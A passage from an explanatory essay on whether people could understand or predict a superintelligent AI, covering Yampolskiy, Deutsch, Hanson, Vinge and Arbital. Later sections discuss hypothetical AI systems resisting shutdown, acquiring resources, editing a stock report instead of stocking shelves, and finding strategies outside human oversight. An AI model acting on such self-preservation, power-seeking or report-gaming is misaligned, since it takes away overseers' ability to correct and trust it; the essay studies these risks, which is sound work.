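A short description can also be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file isn't obviously more enlightening than the file it came from. They regard an explanation as a kind of compression that helps people understand. They acknowledge that research of this kind depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise. Yampolskiy quotes earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague which distinguishes the amount of information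 in a string from how hard it is to understand. That distinction undermines his second step, because the theorem concerns how long descriptions are, not how hard they are to understand.

The second step also requires more than is needed to explain one decision. A model that refuses someone a mortgage may also have learned about chemistry, French and cricket, but most of that knowledge has no bearing on why it refused.

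Yampolskiy considers whether an AI could restrict itself to decisions it knows it can explain. He rejects this because those would not always be the best decisions, and worse decisions could themselves affect safety. This is a real drawback, but the argument doesn't establish how large it would be. People might sensibly prefer the best plan they could understand if it were only slightly worse than the best plan overall.

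### Bigger minds and stronger machines

Yampolskiy also argues from the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A human brain has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have many more. The brain therefore can't represent each state of such a mind with a separate state of its own, and Yampolskiy concludes that no human could ever fully understand it.

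A mind with more possible states than a human brain would be beyond human understanding only if understanding something meant matching its states one for one. Each switch added to a row of light switches doubles the number of possible states, so a long enough row has more states than any brain. A child can still understand the row just by knowing what a switch does and that there are a lot of them. Having all the details isn't enough for understanding, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can read every weight in a neural network and compute its output for any input, and still not understand it.

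Another of Yampolskiy's arguments comes from the theory of automata, the abstract machines that computer scientists rank by the patterns they can recognise. The weakest kind has a fixed number of internal states. It can't check whether the brackets match in every expression, because it has to remember how many are still open, and some expressions have more open brackets than it can count. A machine with an unlimited stack of memory can do it. Yampolskiy suggests that people would be similarly unable to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations.

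But those two machines differ in that one has limited memory and the other has unlimited memory. A real superintelligence would have limited memory too, and a person with a pencil can match brackets for as long as the paper lasts. Yampolskiy concedes that people and superintelligent machines belong to the same class "theoretically, given infinite time", but claims that people would fail in practice.

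I think the practical claim is more plausible than the theorem. Yampolskiy notes that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and imagines a machine that can hold a trillion. If a decision depended on how 50 things all affected one another at once, a reader could write them down but might still never see how they fitted together. Some writers hold that any mind able to follow explanations could work through even this, given enough time and memory. The automata don't settle the matter, because they don't show whether a difficult explanation can always be broken into manageable steps.

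His estimate of where the barrier lies is much less convincing. He predicts that people could not understand any concept that required an IQ above about 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ ranks people against each other. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, so rare that we should expect nobody among eight billion people to reach it. The absence of such scores follows from how psychologists built the scale, so we can't use it to work out which concepts are too hard for people to understand.

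Finally, he appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If we treat decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs, he argues, some decisions must have no explanation. (He adds that the translation need not preserve what the decisions are about.)

This argument treats two questions as one. The first is why the machine made its decision. If a program prints "refuse" when given certain data, anyone can prove that it does by running it and recording each step. The record may be much too long to read, but it always exists, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. The second question is whether the decision was the best one. That might be unprovable in some cases, but then the machine would have no proof either.

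### Decisions without a short explanation

The conclusion that remains is that some decisions may have no explanation that is both short and accurate enough to be useful, which is weaker than an impossibility result. Applicant B was an easy case because we could at least say that it was close. Suppose instead that a machine ranks one drug well above another because of 10,000 small considerations, most of which point the same way, and that no simpler principle lies behind them. Any short list of reasons would be misleading, and the full list would be too long to follow.

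Yampolskiy quotes the writer David Weinberger, who thinks machine learning is showing us that the world may often be too intricate for people to extract general principles from it, even when the underlying rules are simple. If Weinberger is right, the difficulty would lie in the subject matter as much as in the machine, and it would remain even if the machine were more willing or better able to explain itself.

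People already accept abilities in each other that they can't explain. Yampolskiy gives the example of face recognition, which almost everyone can do and almost nobody can explain. This doesn't make our friends incomprehensible to us, partly because we can check whether they recognized the right person, and partly because little else about them depends on how they do it. It would be different if nobody could explain a machine's aims, or its reasons for a plan that affected millions of people. These arguments provide no estimate of how many of the most important decisions would be impossible to explain.

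## The case that people could understand any mind

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded quantum computing, thinks no mind could have reasons that people cannot understand. He calls people "universal explainers", by analogy with universal computers. If he is right, a superintelligence could differ from us only in speed and memory, and we could add more of both.

### Universal explainers

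The analogy comes from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. He described a machine with a few simple operations that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough memory. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense until they run out of memory. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation published by the podcaster Joseph Walker, Deutsch points out that even his washing machine contains a universal computer, because programming a general chip became cheaper than building a special circuit.

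Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that all thinking is computation and that a universal computer can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, subject to limits of speed and memory that technology can remove. This leads to explanatory universality, the thesis that any mind able to follow explanations could eventually follow all of them.

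The thesis that people could understand any mind's reasons doesn't imply that they could predict what it would do. Deutsch thinks that without running such a mind, nobody could prove which ideas it would never have.

His 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* defends the thesis against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes the reply, which is a dilemma:

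- If our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.
- If they lack something that no tool could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable. Deutsch calls this "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural", no better than explaining the seasons by the myth of Persephone.

The second half is weak, because something could be inexplicable to us without being inexplicable in itself, as electrons are to McGinn's monkey.

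Deutsch makes a better argument in *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says that anyone who claims something is impossible needs to explain why. Mathematicians have a proof that some propositions are undecidable, and don't rely on the claim that it would be arrogant to think otherwise. Nobody has a comparable proof that there are ideas people can't understand. That is a good reason not to assume any particular limit, but the claim that there are no limits needs an argument too.

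Another mind might have specialised hardware that ours lacks, such as a brain region for some kind of mathematical insight. Deutsch told Patel that this wouldn't matter, because any such region affects the rest of the brain through electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, and people could add one to their own brains.

As for software, Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that every thinking entity creates explanations in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and then criticising its guesses. But two minds could both work this way even if one could form guesses that the other could not.

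Deutsch's view of apes makes this harder to dismiss. He told Patel that rewiring an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect without extra hardware. If so, the ape already has a universal computer and lacks only the program, which no amount of teaching would supply. People might lack a program too. Deutsch thinks they don't, because he believes minds become universal in a single jump, but in the book he calls this a guess that he "tentatively" accepts.

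The argument also applies only to machines that think in his sense, which means creating explanations. He told Patel that a system without general intelligence could master chess but could never have had the idea for the smartphone. If he is wrong about that, a machine could become very powerful without having any explanations for people to understand.

### Old computers and scientific communities

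The Australian novelist Greg Egan makes much the same case by comparing two of his own computers. He said his 1988 Amiga could run anything his 2008 iMac could, if he had the patience to keep swapping floppy disks. He thinks humans crossed a similar threshold when they mastered abstract reasoning, and that people could therefore understand even the ideas of billion-year-old aliens, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

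Egan's one exception was that the Amiga couldn't respond to outside events in real time. This is a big exception for people dealing with a superintelligence, because they might have to respond to its plans while those plans still mattered.

A reader commenting on *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) wondered how much it matters that minds can be universal computers. Einstein explained his ideas to other people, and an alien moderately smarter than Einstein could presumably explain its ideas to him. Even if all of them are universal computers, we can't infer from that how difficult the explaining would be.

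In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall asks a slightly different question, which is whether a learning system can reach a level at which it can improve itself without limit. He gives evidence on both sides. The evidence against is that chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimp-level AI, and that every program designed to improve itself had stalled by 2007. The evidence for is that people can't picture a four-dimensional object, but they can represent one mathematically, predict its properties, and get better at this with practice.

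Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example. Individual scientists forget things, get set in their ways and die, but the community keeps their results and replaces its assumptions when they fail. He sees no upper limit to what it can learn. He concludes that machines may be faster and store more, but will differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

The record of science is the best evidence for explanatory universality. Human brains evolved in hunter-gatherers, yet they can do quantum physics, so they can't be narrowly adapted to the problems of hunting and gathering. However, the record contains only ideas that people managed to understand, so it would look the same if other ideas were beyond us.

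Hall suspects, however, that the average person is just below the level of universality. He says that people like Newton are generally thought to have seen things that others couldn't, however long they took. So in his version of the argument, humanity can understand any mind even though most individual people may not be able to.

Patel raised a similar problem with Deutsch. By Patel's figures, more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing, and whether Deutsch's theory fails if they can't. Deutsch replied that, except in cases of brain damage, the obstacle is software. He said such people in effect live in a different culture and would have to learn a great deal about ours before quantum computing made sense to them. He compared them to an acquaintance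 who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

Even if this is right, it makes "could understand" a very weak claim. If a person would need years of re-education to understand a machine's plans, and will never get it, the machine cannot in practice explain those plans to them.

### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a related thesis, mainly about a machine's inner workings. They describe it using the set H of concepts that a person understands and the set M of concepts that a machine understands.

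- If M lies wholly inside H, the person can immediately understand every concept the machine uses.
- If M extends beyond H, the machine has some concepts that the person does not. The person may be able to learn some of these, with effort and a good explanation.
- Alien concepts are the ones that remain. They matter to the machine's computation, and nobody can translate them into terms that humans grasp.

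The strong form of the principle is that humans can understand everything important for the machine's behaviour, and the weak form is that they can understand most of its important behaviour. Both apply to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", roughly a group of minds that can all explain the same things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the exact definition to future work. They allow people to use memory devices and other aids, and they don't require the understanding to be quick.

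Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, depends on the weak form because researchers have to express their findings in concepts that people can grasp. An explanation would have gaps if a few of the network's concepts were alien, but researchers could not write one at all if most of the important concepts were. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a convincing disproof of the weak form should therefore make people in the field consider changing direction.

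They call the principle a conjecture, offer no arguments that it is true, and ask other researchers to define it precisely and then prove or refute it. Its importance to interpretability gives people a reason to want it to be true but isn't evidence for it.

The weak form also requires more than it may appear to. Suppose a machine has 1,000 concepts. People already have 700 of them, could learn another 250, and could never grasp the last 50, or 5%. If each decision draws on 20 concepts picked at random, the chance that it avoids all 50 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The other 64% of decisions would involve at least one concept beyond human grasp. A machine could therefore have few such concepts and still behave in ways that people mostly couldn't fully explain. However, real concepts aren't picked at random, and people can often follow a decision despite missing one of the ideas behind it.

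Showing that people can understand a concept is also much easier than showing that they can't, because one person who learns it is enough proof. Even a hundred failed lessons might only mean that the teaching was bad. Experiments that try to teach machine concepts to people are therefore most informative when they succeed.

### Nineteen years of reading

The main objection to all these versions is that people might be able to understand something in principle but not in the time they have. Suppose a machine explains a plan in ten million steps, and a competent person can follow each step in one minute. That person would need about 19 years to finish if they read without stopping, or 57 years at eight hours a day. They could understand every step, but the explanation would be no use to someone who had to approve or reject the plan within a week.

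The machine would also keep producing plans while people read the first one. Hall, who believes in universality, estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run 1,000 times as fast as a person thinks and could produce a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. A commenter in *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* argued that such speed could make a mind incomprehensible even if it didn't differ from ours in quality. Most people can't follow one Einstein at normal speed, let alone thousands of Einsteins thinking 1,000 times faster.

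Defenders of universality can reply that nobody has to read an explanation in its longest form. Suppose someone adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to ten million, one at a time, at one addition a minute. This also takes 19 years. But the first and last numbers add up to 10,000,001, as do the second and second-last, and so on through five million pairs. The total is 5,000,000 × 10,000,001, or 50,000,005,000,000. The short method takes a few minutes and is a better explanation, because it shows how to add up any other list of this kind.

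Much of the progress in mathematics has come from shortcuts like this. Children can now do long division because they learn a number system in which a digit's position shows its value. Once people have a good concept, they can replace pages of steps with one word or symbol and use that concept to build the next.

People can also divide the work. If 1,000 readers each read 10,000 steps, they would finish in three weeks of eight-hour days. If each reader then summarized their share in one line, a coordinator could read all the summaries in about 17 hours. But nobody would have followed the whole argument, and the readers might miss a mistake in how the parts fit together.

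This has happened in mathematics. About 100 mathematicians worked on classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large class of symmetries, and published their results in hundreds of articles. One of the project's leaders announced in 1983 that the work was complete, but one part still lacked a proof. Two other mathematicians finally published that proof in 2004, and it ran to more than 1,000 pages.

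How far these methods help depends on the subject. Adding the numbers from 1 to ten million can be shortened because the numbers follow a pattern. But an argument for preferring one drug to another that rests on 10,000 small considerations might hardly shorten. Even when a machine's knowledge compresses well, people may need to learn many new concepts before they can understand the compressed version.

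### Following the steps without understanding

Another gap in the argument is that people may not be able to understand every explanation, even though their brains can carry out any computation. A person can execute a program by hand, for example, without understanding any of it.

One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* illustrated this with his own childhood. He said that in kindergarten he could have learned the rules of Boolean logic, which underlie every computer, and so could have carried out any computational operation. But he would have had no idea why he was applying the rules, and couldn't have worked out one he had forgotten. Another commenter said that with an endless notebook and unlimited time he could probably calculate a value of the Ackermann function, which gives unimaginably large results even for small inputs, but he didn't think this would help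 him understand the result.

The discussion also included John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle used it to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The objection to Deutsch relies only on the less controversial point that the *man* doesn't understand Chinese, even if the whole system of man, rules and paper does.

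Computational universality shows at most that a human brain with enough paper could run any mind. This is a serious problem for the argument in Deutsch's 2019 essay, which moves directly from emulation to thinking. An immortal clerk who worked through a superintelligence's program with a pencil would know which symbol to write next, but might have no idea what the superintelligence was thinking about.

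A defender of Deutsch replied in the same discussion that the passages from *The Beginning of Infinity* aren't about computational universality. Deutsch discusses being a universal explainer separately, which he would hardly need to do if the two were the same. *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments*, an essay that draws on Deutsch, gives the definition this defence needs, which is that universal explainers create new explanations that past data did not contain. A clerk who only follows rules is not a counterexample, because the clerk does not create explanations.

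This answers the objection, but it gives up the strongest support for the thesis. Turing's theorem is about computation, so if explaining is something more, the theorem doesn't show that people can explain everything, and Deutsch needs another reason to think so. The critic in the discussion made this point, and added that if there were something humans couldn't think of, they would have no way to think of it. At most they might notice that they were confused. Explanatory universality is then a conjecture. The record of science and the lack of any proven barrier are respectable evidence for it, but much weaker than a theorem.

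### Enhancing people

Shorter explanations and more readers don't make any individual reader faster. Deutsch told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification, and thought it was probably a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than building a machine from scratch, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He counted ordinary tools as amplification, and thought that even in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. These took place, and for a time a strong team could beat an engine playing alone, but engines are now so good that a human partner adds little.

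Vinge also considered connecting computers directly to the brain, and estimated that a link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second. Someone who reads ordinary text at 250 words a minute takes in about 200 bits a second, so the link would be 5,000 times as fast. It would do little to shorten the 19-year explanation, though, because the reader spends most of each minute thinking about the step rather than reading it.

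A computer could take over some of the thinking, but the brain would still limit the speed of the rest. If each step took six seconds of work by the brain and a computer did everything else instantly, the 19 years would become 1.9 years, and a faster computer could not reduce that further. Going faster would require speeding up or replacing the biological part too. Patel doubted that anyone could expand the brain's speed and memory as easily as Deutsch assumes.

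*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence rather than show that human intelligence had been universal all along. The commenter who remembered kindergarten took a middle view. He agreed that if somebody upgraded his brain slowly enough for the new parts to feel like his own, his future self could come to understand anything, but he said that self couldn't explain it all to him as he is now. Vinge had a similar worry, asking what fellow-feeling a mind that kept growing could have for the one it started as.

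Enhancement might also leave unenhanced people behind. Vinge feared that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because evolution has made humans treat competition as deadly. He thought a machine built from scratch might be more benign. The best he hoped for unaltered people was kind treatment, perhaps with the appearance of still being in charge. Deutsch points out that people have used technology to help them think since the invention of writing. But writing is more than 5,000 years old, and by Patel's figures many adults in a rich country still can't use it well.

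Unenhanced people would depend on enhanced people to explain the superintelligence to them. If the gap were large, the explanation might have to pass through several levels of enhancement, with each group simplifying it for the one below. If each simplification kept 90% of what mattered, only about 35% would be left after ten of them, and the people at the end would have no easy way to tell what was missing.

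## The case that people could predict a mind they do not understand

Even if nobody could understand a superintelligence, people might still be able to predict some of what it did. Hal Finney, a programmer, argued this in the 1998 Extropians debate. He started from the comparison that posthumans (the minds that come after ours) are to humans as humans are to insects, which people usually use to argue the opposite.

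### Insects, bankers and goldfish

In the selected posts by Finney and colleagues, Finney grants that insects probably don't understand anything, but says evolution has given them a model of the world, which a butterfly uses to find flowers and avoid predators. This model still works, up to a point, when insects deal with people. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people, some of whom are trying to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches thrive around people. In the same way, people might draw "some simple conclusions" about posthumans without following their thoughts.

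Finney judges an insect's success only by what its own model covers, which weakens the argument. A cockroach that runs from a foot has no defence against poisoned bait, which works because people have predicted what cockroaches eat. Insects also inherited their reactions from many generations of ancestors that lived among large animals, whereas people would have no such preparation for a superintelligence. Some human predictions would probably hold, but they might not be the ones people most needed.

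Hanson relied on theory instead of instinct. In July 1998 he argued with Eugene Leitl, who held that a forecast past the arrival of superintelligence could safely exclude only what the laws of physics forbid. Hanson replied in *Re: The Singularity* (1998) that a forecast doesn't need to exclude anything to be useful, as long as it gives better odds than guessing. In his post of 20 July, he added that knowledge doesn't come labelled with the years it applies to. He argued that the best experts in banking already know things that bear on banking after a singularity, and that people in 1998 knew more about the year 2098 than people in 1898 did. He expected knowledge of the future to fade gradually rather than drop suddenly to nothing.

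His main tools were economics and natural selection. If some parts of a posthuman civilisation spread, and do so in different ways, the strategies that spread best will become common. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson considers a world in which people can copy their minds into computers. He predicts that most of these copies would value life even when it was hard or short, that they would reproduce quickly, and that wages would fall while total wealth rose. He reached these specific predictions without knowing what any of the copies would be thinking.

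Dan Clemmensen, another member of the list, objected that selection needs a population, that only one superintelligence would matter to us, and that it could change its own motives. Hanson replied that cultures have had a lot of control over their own values for thousands of years, but selection has still had a big effect on which cultures survive. That is a good answer if many minds are competing, but it is less convincing for a single mind, which might check every copy of itself for changes and so leave very little variation for selection to act on.

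Someone else compared people thinking about posthumans to children trying to understand adults. Hanson thought this supported his side, since nearly all children succeed. But they succeed by becoming adults, so the comparison may only show that people could understand posthumans by becoming posthuman. Leitl went further and called long-range forecasts dangerous, because they give people the illusion that they can plan sensibly. This is a fair warning about detailed forecasts, but anyone who prepares for superintelligence relies on some forecast, even if only that preparation could make a difference.

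Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher minds in at least a general way. His intuition was still that Hanson was wrong, and he kept his comparison of people to goldfish. But he had also come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, while drawing on an enormous amount of unconscious processing. Such a mind would be like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

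By then the two sides were closer than their slogans suggest. Hanson found it hard to object to Vinge's milder phrase, "qualitatively less understandable", and instead disputed how soon and how fast the change would come. Even the goldfish comparison allows for some prediction. A goldfish can learn to expect food when a person comes to the edge of the pond, but it has no way of knowing that the family plans to fill the pond in.

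### Predicting the winner but not the moves

At the time, Yudkowsky described part of this debate as a battle of analogies, but he later made a more exact argument based on chess. In *Belief in Intelligence*, published on Read the Sequences, he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a brilliant player if you have no idea what he will play. A weak player trying to guess Kasparov's next move would choose the best move he could see, and he would make the same guess for an ordinary grandmaster. Believing that Kasparov is better changes only the weak player's prediction of who will win.

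Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, from a website about AI alignment, explains why the moves of a better player have to be unpredictable:

1. Suppose an observer could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match.
2. The observer could then play chess by asking, in each position, what Deep Blue would do, and doing that.
3. This observer would play as well as Deep Blue.
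4. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves.

Under Vingean uncertainty, an observer becomes less confident about what an agent will do and more confident about the outcome.

*Arbital's Vinge's Principle* raises the objection that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its whole program on paper. This is true but impractical. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position a minute without a break would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. A person who did finish could also play like Deep Blue, though very slowly, which is consistent with the argument that anyone who can predict a player's exact moves can play as well as that player.

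The argument rules out predicting *every* move. A club player can guess many of a grandmaster's moves, because some are forced and others are routine, but will still lose to the few he didn't foresee. An observer who predicts most of what a smarter machine does may therefore miss the actions that matter most.

Chess ratings put a number on the other half of the idea, which is confidence in the result. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is *D* points higher than the opponent's has an expected score per game of

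*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If the players are equal, *E* is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over 100 games, the player with the 400-point lead should score about 91 points, perhaps by winning 82 games and drawing 18.

Someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can make this forecast, because the ratings come entirely from past results. But a machine has to play many games against rated opponents before anyone can rate it, and a machine doing something for the first time will have no such record.

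Arbital uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to show that a forecast of a game's result can reflect knowledge that is missing from forecasts of its moves. On each turn, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the forecast of the result should be very different. Suppose the observer unknowingly assigns a total probability of 5% to blunders on every turn. RandomBlue then has an 87% chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves, while Deep Blue will probably not blunder at all.

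The observer should also react differently to surprises. A move that the observer thought unlikely is probably a mistake if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move probably has a strength that the observer missed. An observer with unlimited computing power would not need this kind of reasoning, because it could work out where every move led.

Yampolskiy makes an impossibility argument about prediction similar to his arguments about explanation. He cites Rice's theorem, under which no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a particular kind of behaviour. Proofs about individual programs are still possible, such as a proof that a program whose only instruction is to print 3 will never print 7. Yampolskiy's conclusion also concerns precise predictions of what a machine will do, so it does not rule out knowing how things will turn out.

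### What the forecast needs

A chess forecast is easy because everyone knows that both players are trying to win, and the rules define a win. The beginner's bet on the engine depends on the engine's aim as well as its strength. If the engine were set to lose narrowly, as the father in the earlier example set one for his daughter, the beginner would lose the bet even though the engine was just as skilful.

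Arbital suggests that people could infer a machine's unknown goal from its record. If its past actions all led to results that fit one short description, that description may be its goal, and people can expect similar results in the future. But several goals can fit the same record. A machine that has kept a warehouse correctly stocked for years might be aiming for the right number of boxes on the shelves, or for the right number on the stock report. These goals lead to the same actions until the machine can edit the report. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable, because they are more likely to find ways of changing the report that nobody had thought of.

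The forecast also depends on a mismatch in ability. If two equally capable superintelligences opposed each other, the Elo formula would give each an expected score of 0.5, and an observer could only guess which would win. The task must also reward skill. A superintelligence would have no advantage at guessing the results of fair coin tosses, and the pinball example showed that it would have almost no advantage at predicting some physical processes.

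### Options that nobody considered

Everyone can list the legal moves in chess, but in other settings a smarter agent may use an option that an observer never considered. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when an observer can't cover all its possible strategies in advance. Simple games are an exception. In noughts and crosses, no player, however intelligent, can beat a person who knows the basic strategy.

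That is true only while the game stays on the board. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich if it has too many varied strategies for people to search through all the best ones, and if the known rules do not let them say for certain that some result is impossible. A real game of chess is much richer than chess as a set of rules. *Real is rich* lists what a player in a real game could do, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referee, or switching pieces while nobody is looking.

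According to Arbital, a program can be less competent than people overall and still be unpredictable to them, because it searches among strategies that people find hard to explore. In Arbital's view, most stories about AI systems doing surprising things are of this kind. A surprising strategy is therefore not good evidence of a superior mind.

A harder case is a strategy that people wouldn't recognise as good even if they saw it. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking somebody from the 10th century how people in the 20th might cool their houses. The person could suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. But if shown an exact plan of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a motor.

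*Strong uncontainability* gives arguments on both sides of whether people would be in this position with a superintelligence. People in the 10th century couldn't have anticipated the 20th, even though they had the same kind of brain as we do, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know the whole truth about nature. Human psychology in particular is complicated and only partly understood, so it may contain many undiscovered weaknesses. On the other hand, we understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no mind, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. The fact that we see no aliens is also weak evidence that faster-than-light travel is impossible, since their absence would be even harder to explain if it were possible.

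These arguments suggest that the answer depends on the subject. People can be fairly confident about limits in chemistry and much less confident about what somebody could persuade them to do.

The air conditioner also shows that a correct forecast can leave out side effects. Suppose the person from the 10th century had predicted that later people would have cool houses, because they would be clever and would want them. The prediction would have been right, but nobody could have inferred from it that air conditioners would for decades use gases that damaged the ozone layer. Knowing an agent's aim helps people predict whether it will achieve the aim, but is little help in predicting side effects that the agent doesn't care about. Those side effects may matter more than the aim to the people who have to live with them.

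### Resources and self-preservation

People might be able to predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and try to keep their goals unchanged, unless their designers prevented it. Bostrom developed the idea in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) and called it instrumental convergence, because systems with different final goals would pursue these same things as means to those goals. For example, a machine whose goal was to prove theorems and one whose goal was to cure malaria would both get more done with more computers, and neither could keep working if someone switched it off.

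Arbital applies the same reasoning to a giant alien machine. Engineers who found metal pipes in it could guess that the metal was there to keep the pipes in shape. If they found superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried power efficiently. They could infer that an intelligence had designed the machine for some purpose, without knowing the purpose.

A toy example shows how a machine could prefer to stay on without any fear of death. Suppose it can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes in a random order, there is a 75% chance that its favourite is one of the three that require staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021).

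Omohundro and Bostrom found this kind of predictability alarming. If they are right, people could most confidently predict that a superintelligence they didn't understand would resist being switched off and would compete with them for energy and materials. They couldn't predict how it would do so, because it might use options they had never considered, so they could expect to lose without knowing which threat to defend against.

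In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questioned the thesis. Using decision theory, he found that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its present desires, and that give it more choices later. He didn't find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

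The toy example helps explain the disagreement. Staying on looked attractive because it led to three outcomes and shutdown led to one. But if shutdown also led to three outcomes the machine might care about, such as a different person taking over its work in each, the preference would disappear. Acquiring resources can also close off options, as when a machine seizes a power station and starts a fight it might otherwise have avoided.

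Christian Tarsney's "Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?" (2025) offers a partial reply to such doubts. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But he accepts that the claim may not help much with prediction, because people who don't know an agent's goals can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. The claim is more predictive for an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, because an agent that controlled everything could get whatever any other option would have given it, so people would have less need to know what it wanted.

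Instrumental convergence is therefore least reliable for modest systems, and more reliable for the weakly godlike minds that people would find hardest to understand. Developers also train real machines, usually to complete tasks, rather than giving them random goals. A machine that is good at completing tasks will often have some use for time, money and computing power. The same training could also teach it to stop when told to, and we can't infer from the argument about random goals which lesson would be stronger.

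### Machines that must trust their successors

The chess argument applies to any agent and any smarter one, so it also applies to an AI that builds a smarter successor. The AI can't know exactly what the successor will do. As Arbital explains, it therefore has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will observe, what state it will be in or how it will act. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a successor, or about one's own future self, under this restriction. The AI can reach only general conclusions, such as that its successor will have good grounds for whatever it does, and not specific ones, such as that it will move a particular rook.

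Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed attempts to make this precise in "Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents" (2015). In the models they discuss, an agent acts only on formal proofs, and this leads to a surprising difficulty:

1. The successor will take an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Its builder doesn't know which actions these will be.
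2. To approve the successor, the builder therefore needs a general guarantee that anything the successor can prove safe really is safe.
3. If both use the same system of proof, the builder has to prove that its own system can be trusted.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. If a system can prove "if I can prove *P*, then *P* is true", it can already prove *P*. A system that could prove this for every *P* could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods.

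The builder can avoid the problem by giving its successor a weaker system of proof, which the builder's own system can show to be reliable. But the successor would then have to give its own successor a still weaker system. The machines might get faster and better informed while the proofs they could trust became more limited. Researchers have found partial solutions, each with drawbacks.

Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real machines would rely entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because they were the best available model of how to reason about an agent without predicting its every action. Today's systems rely on testing. The model that edited its own weights, described earlier, kept or withdrew each edit depending on how the model then scored on a set of problems. Testing avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem, but a test covers only the situations somebody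 thought to include, and a smarter successor may find options that its predecessor's tests left out.

A self-improving AI would thus have a version of the problem that people have with it, though the gap at each step might be much smaller. An AI that cared about its goals might refuse to build a successor unless it was confident the successor would share them, which would slow self-improvement. A less careful AI might build a successor with different goals. Both that AI and the people who had correctly worked out its goals would then be wrong about the successor's.

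## How fast the gap would open

Writers on AI use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is "hard" if it is very fast and "soft" if it is gradual. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

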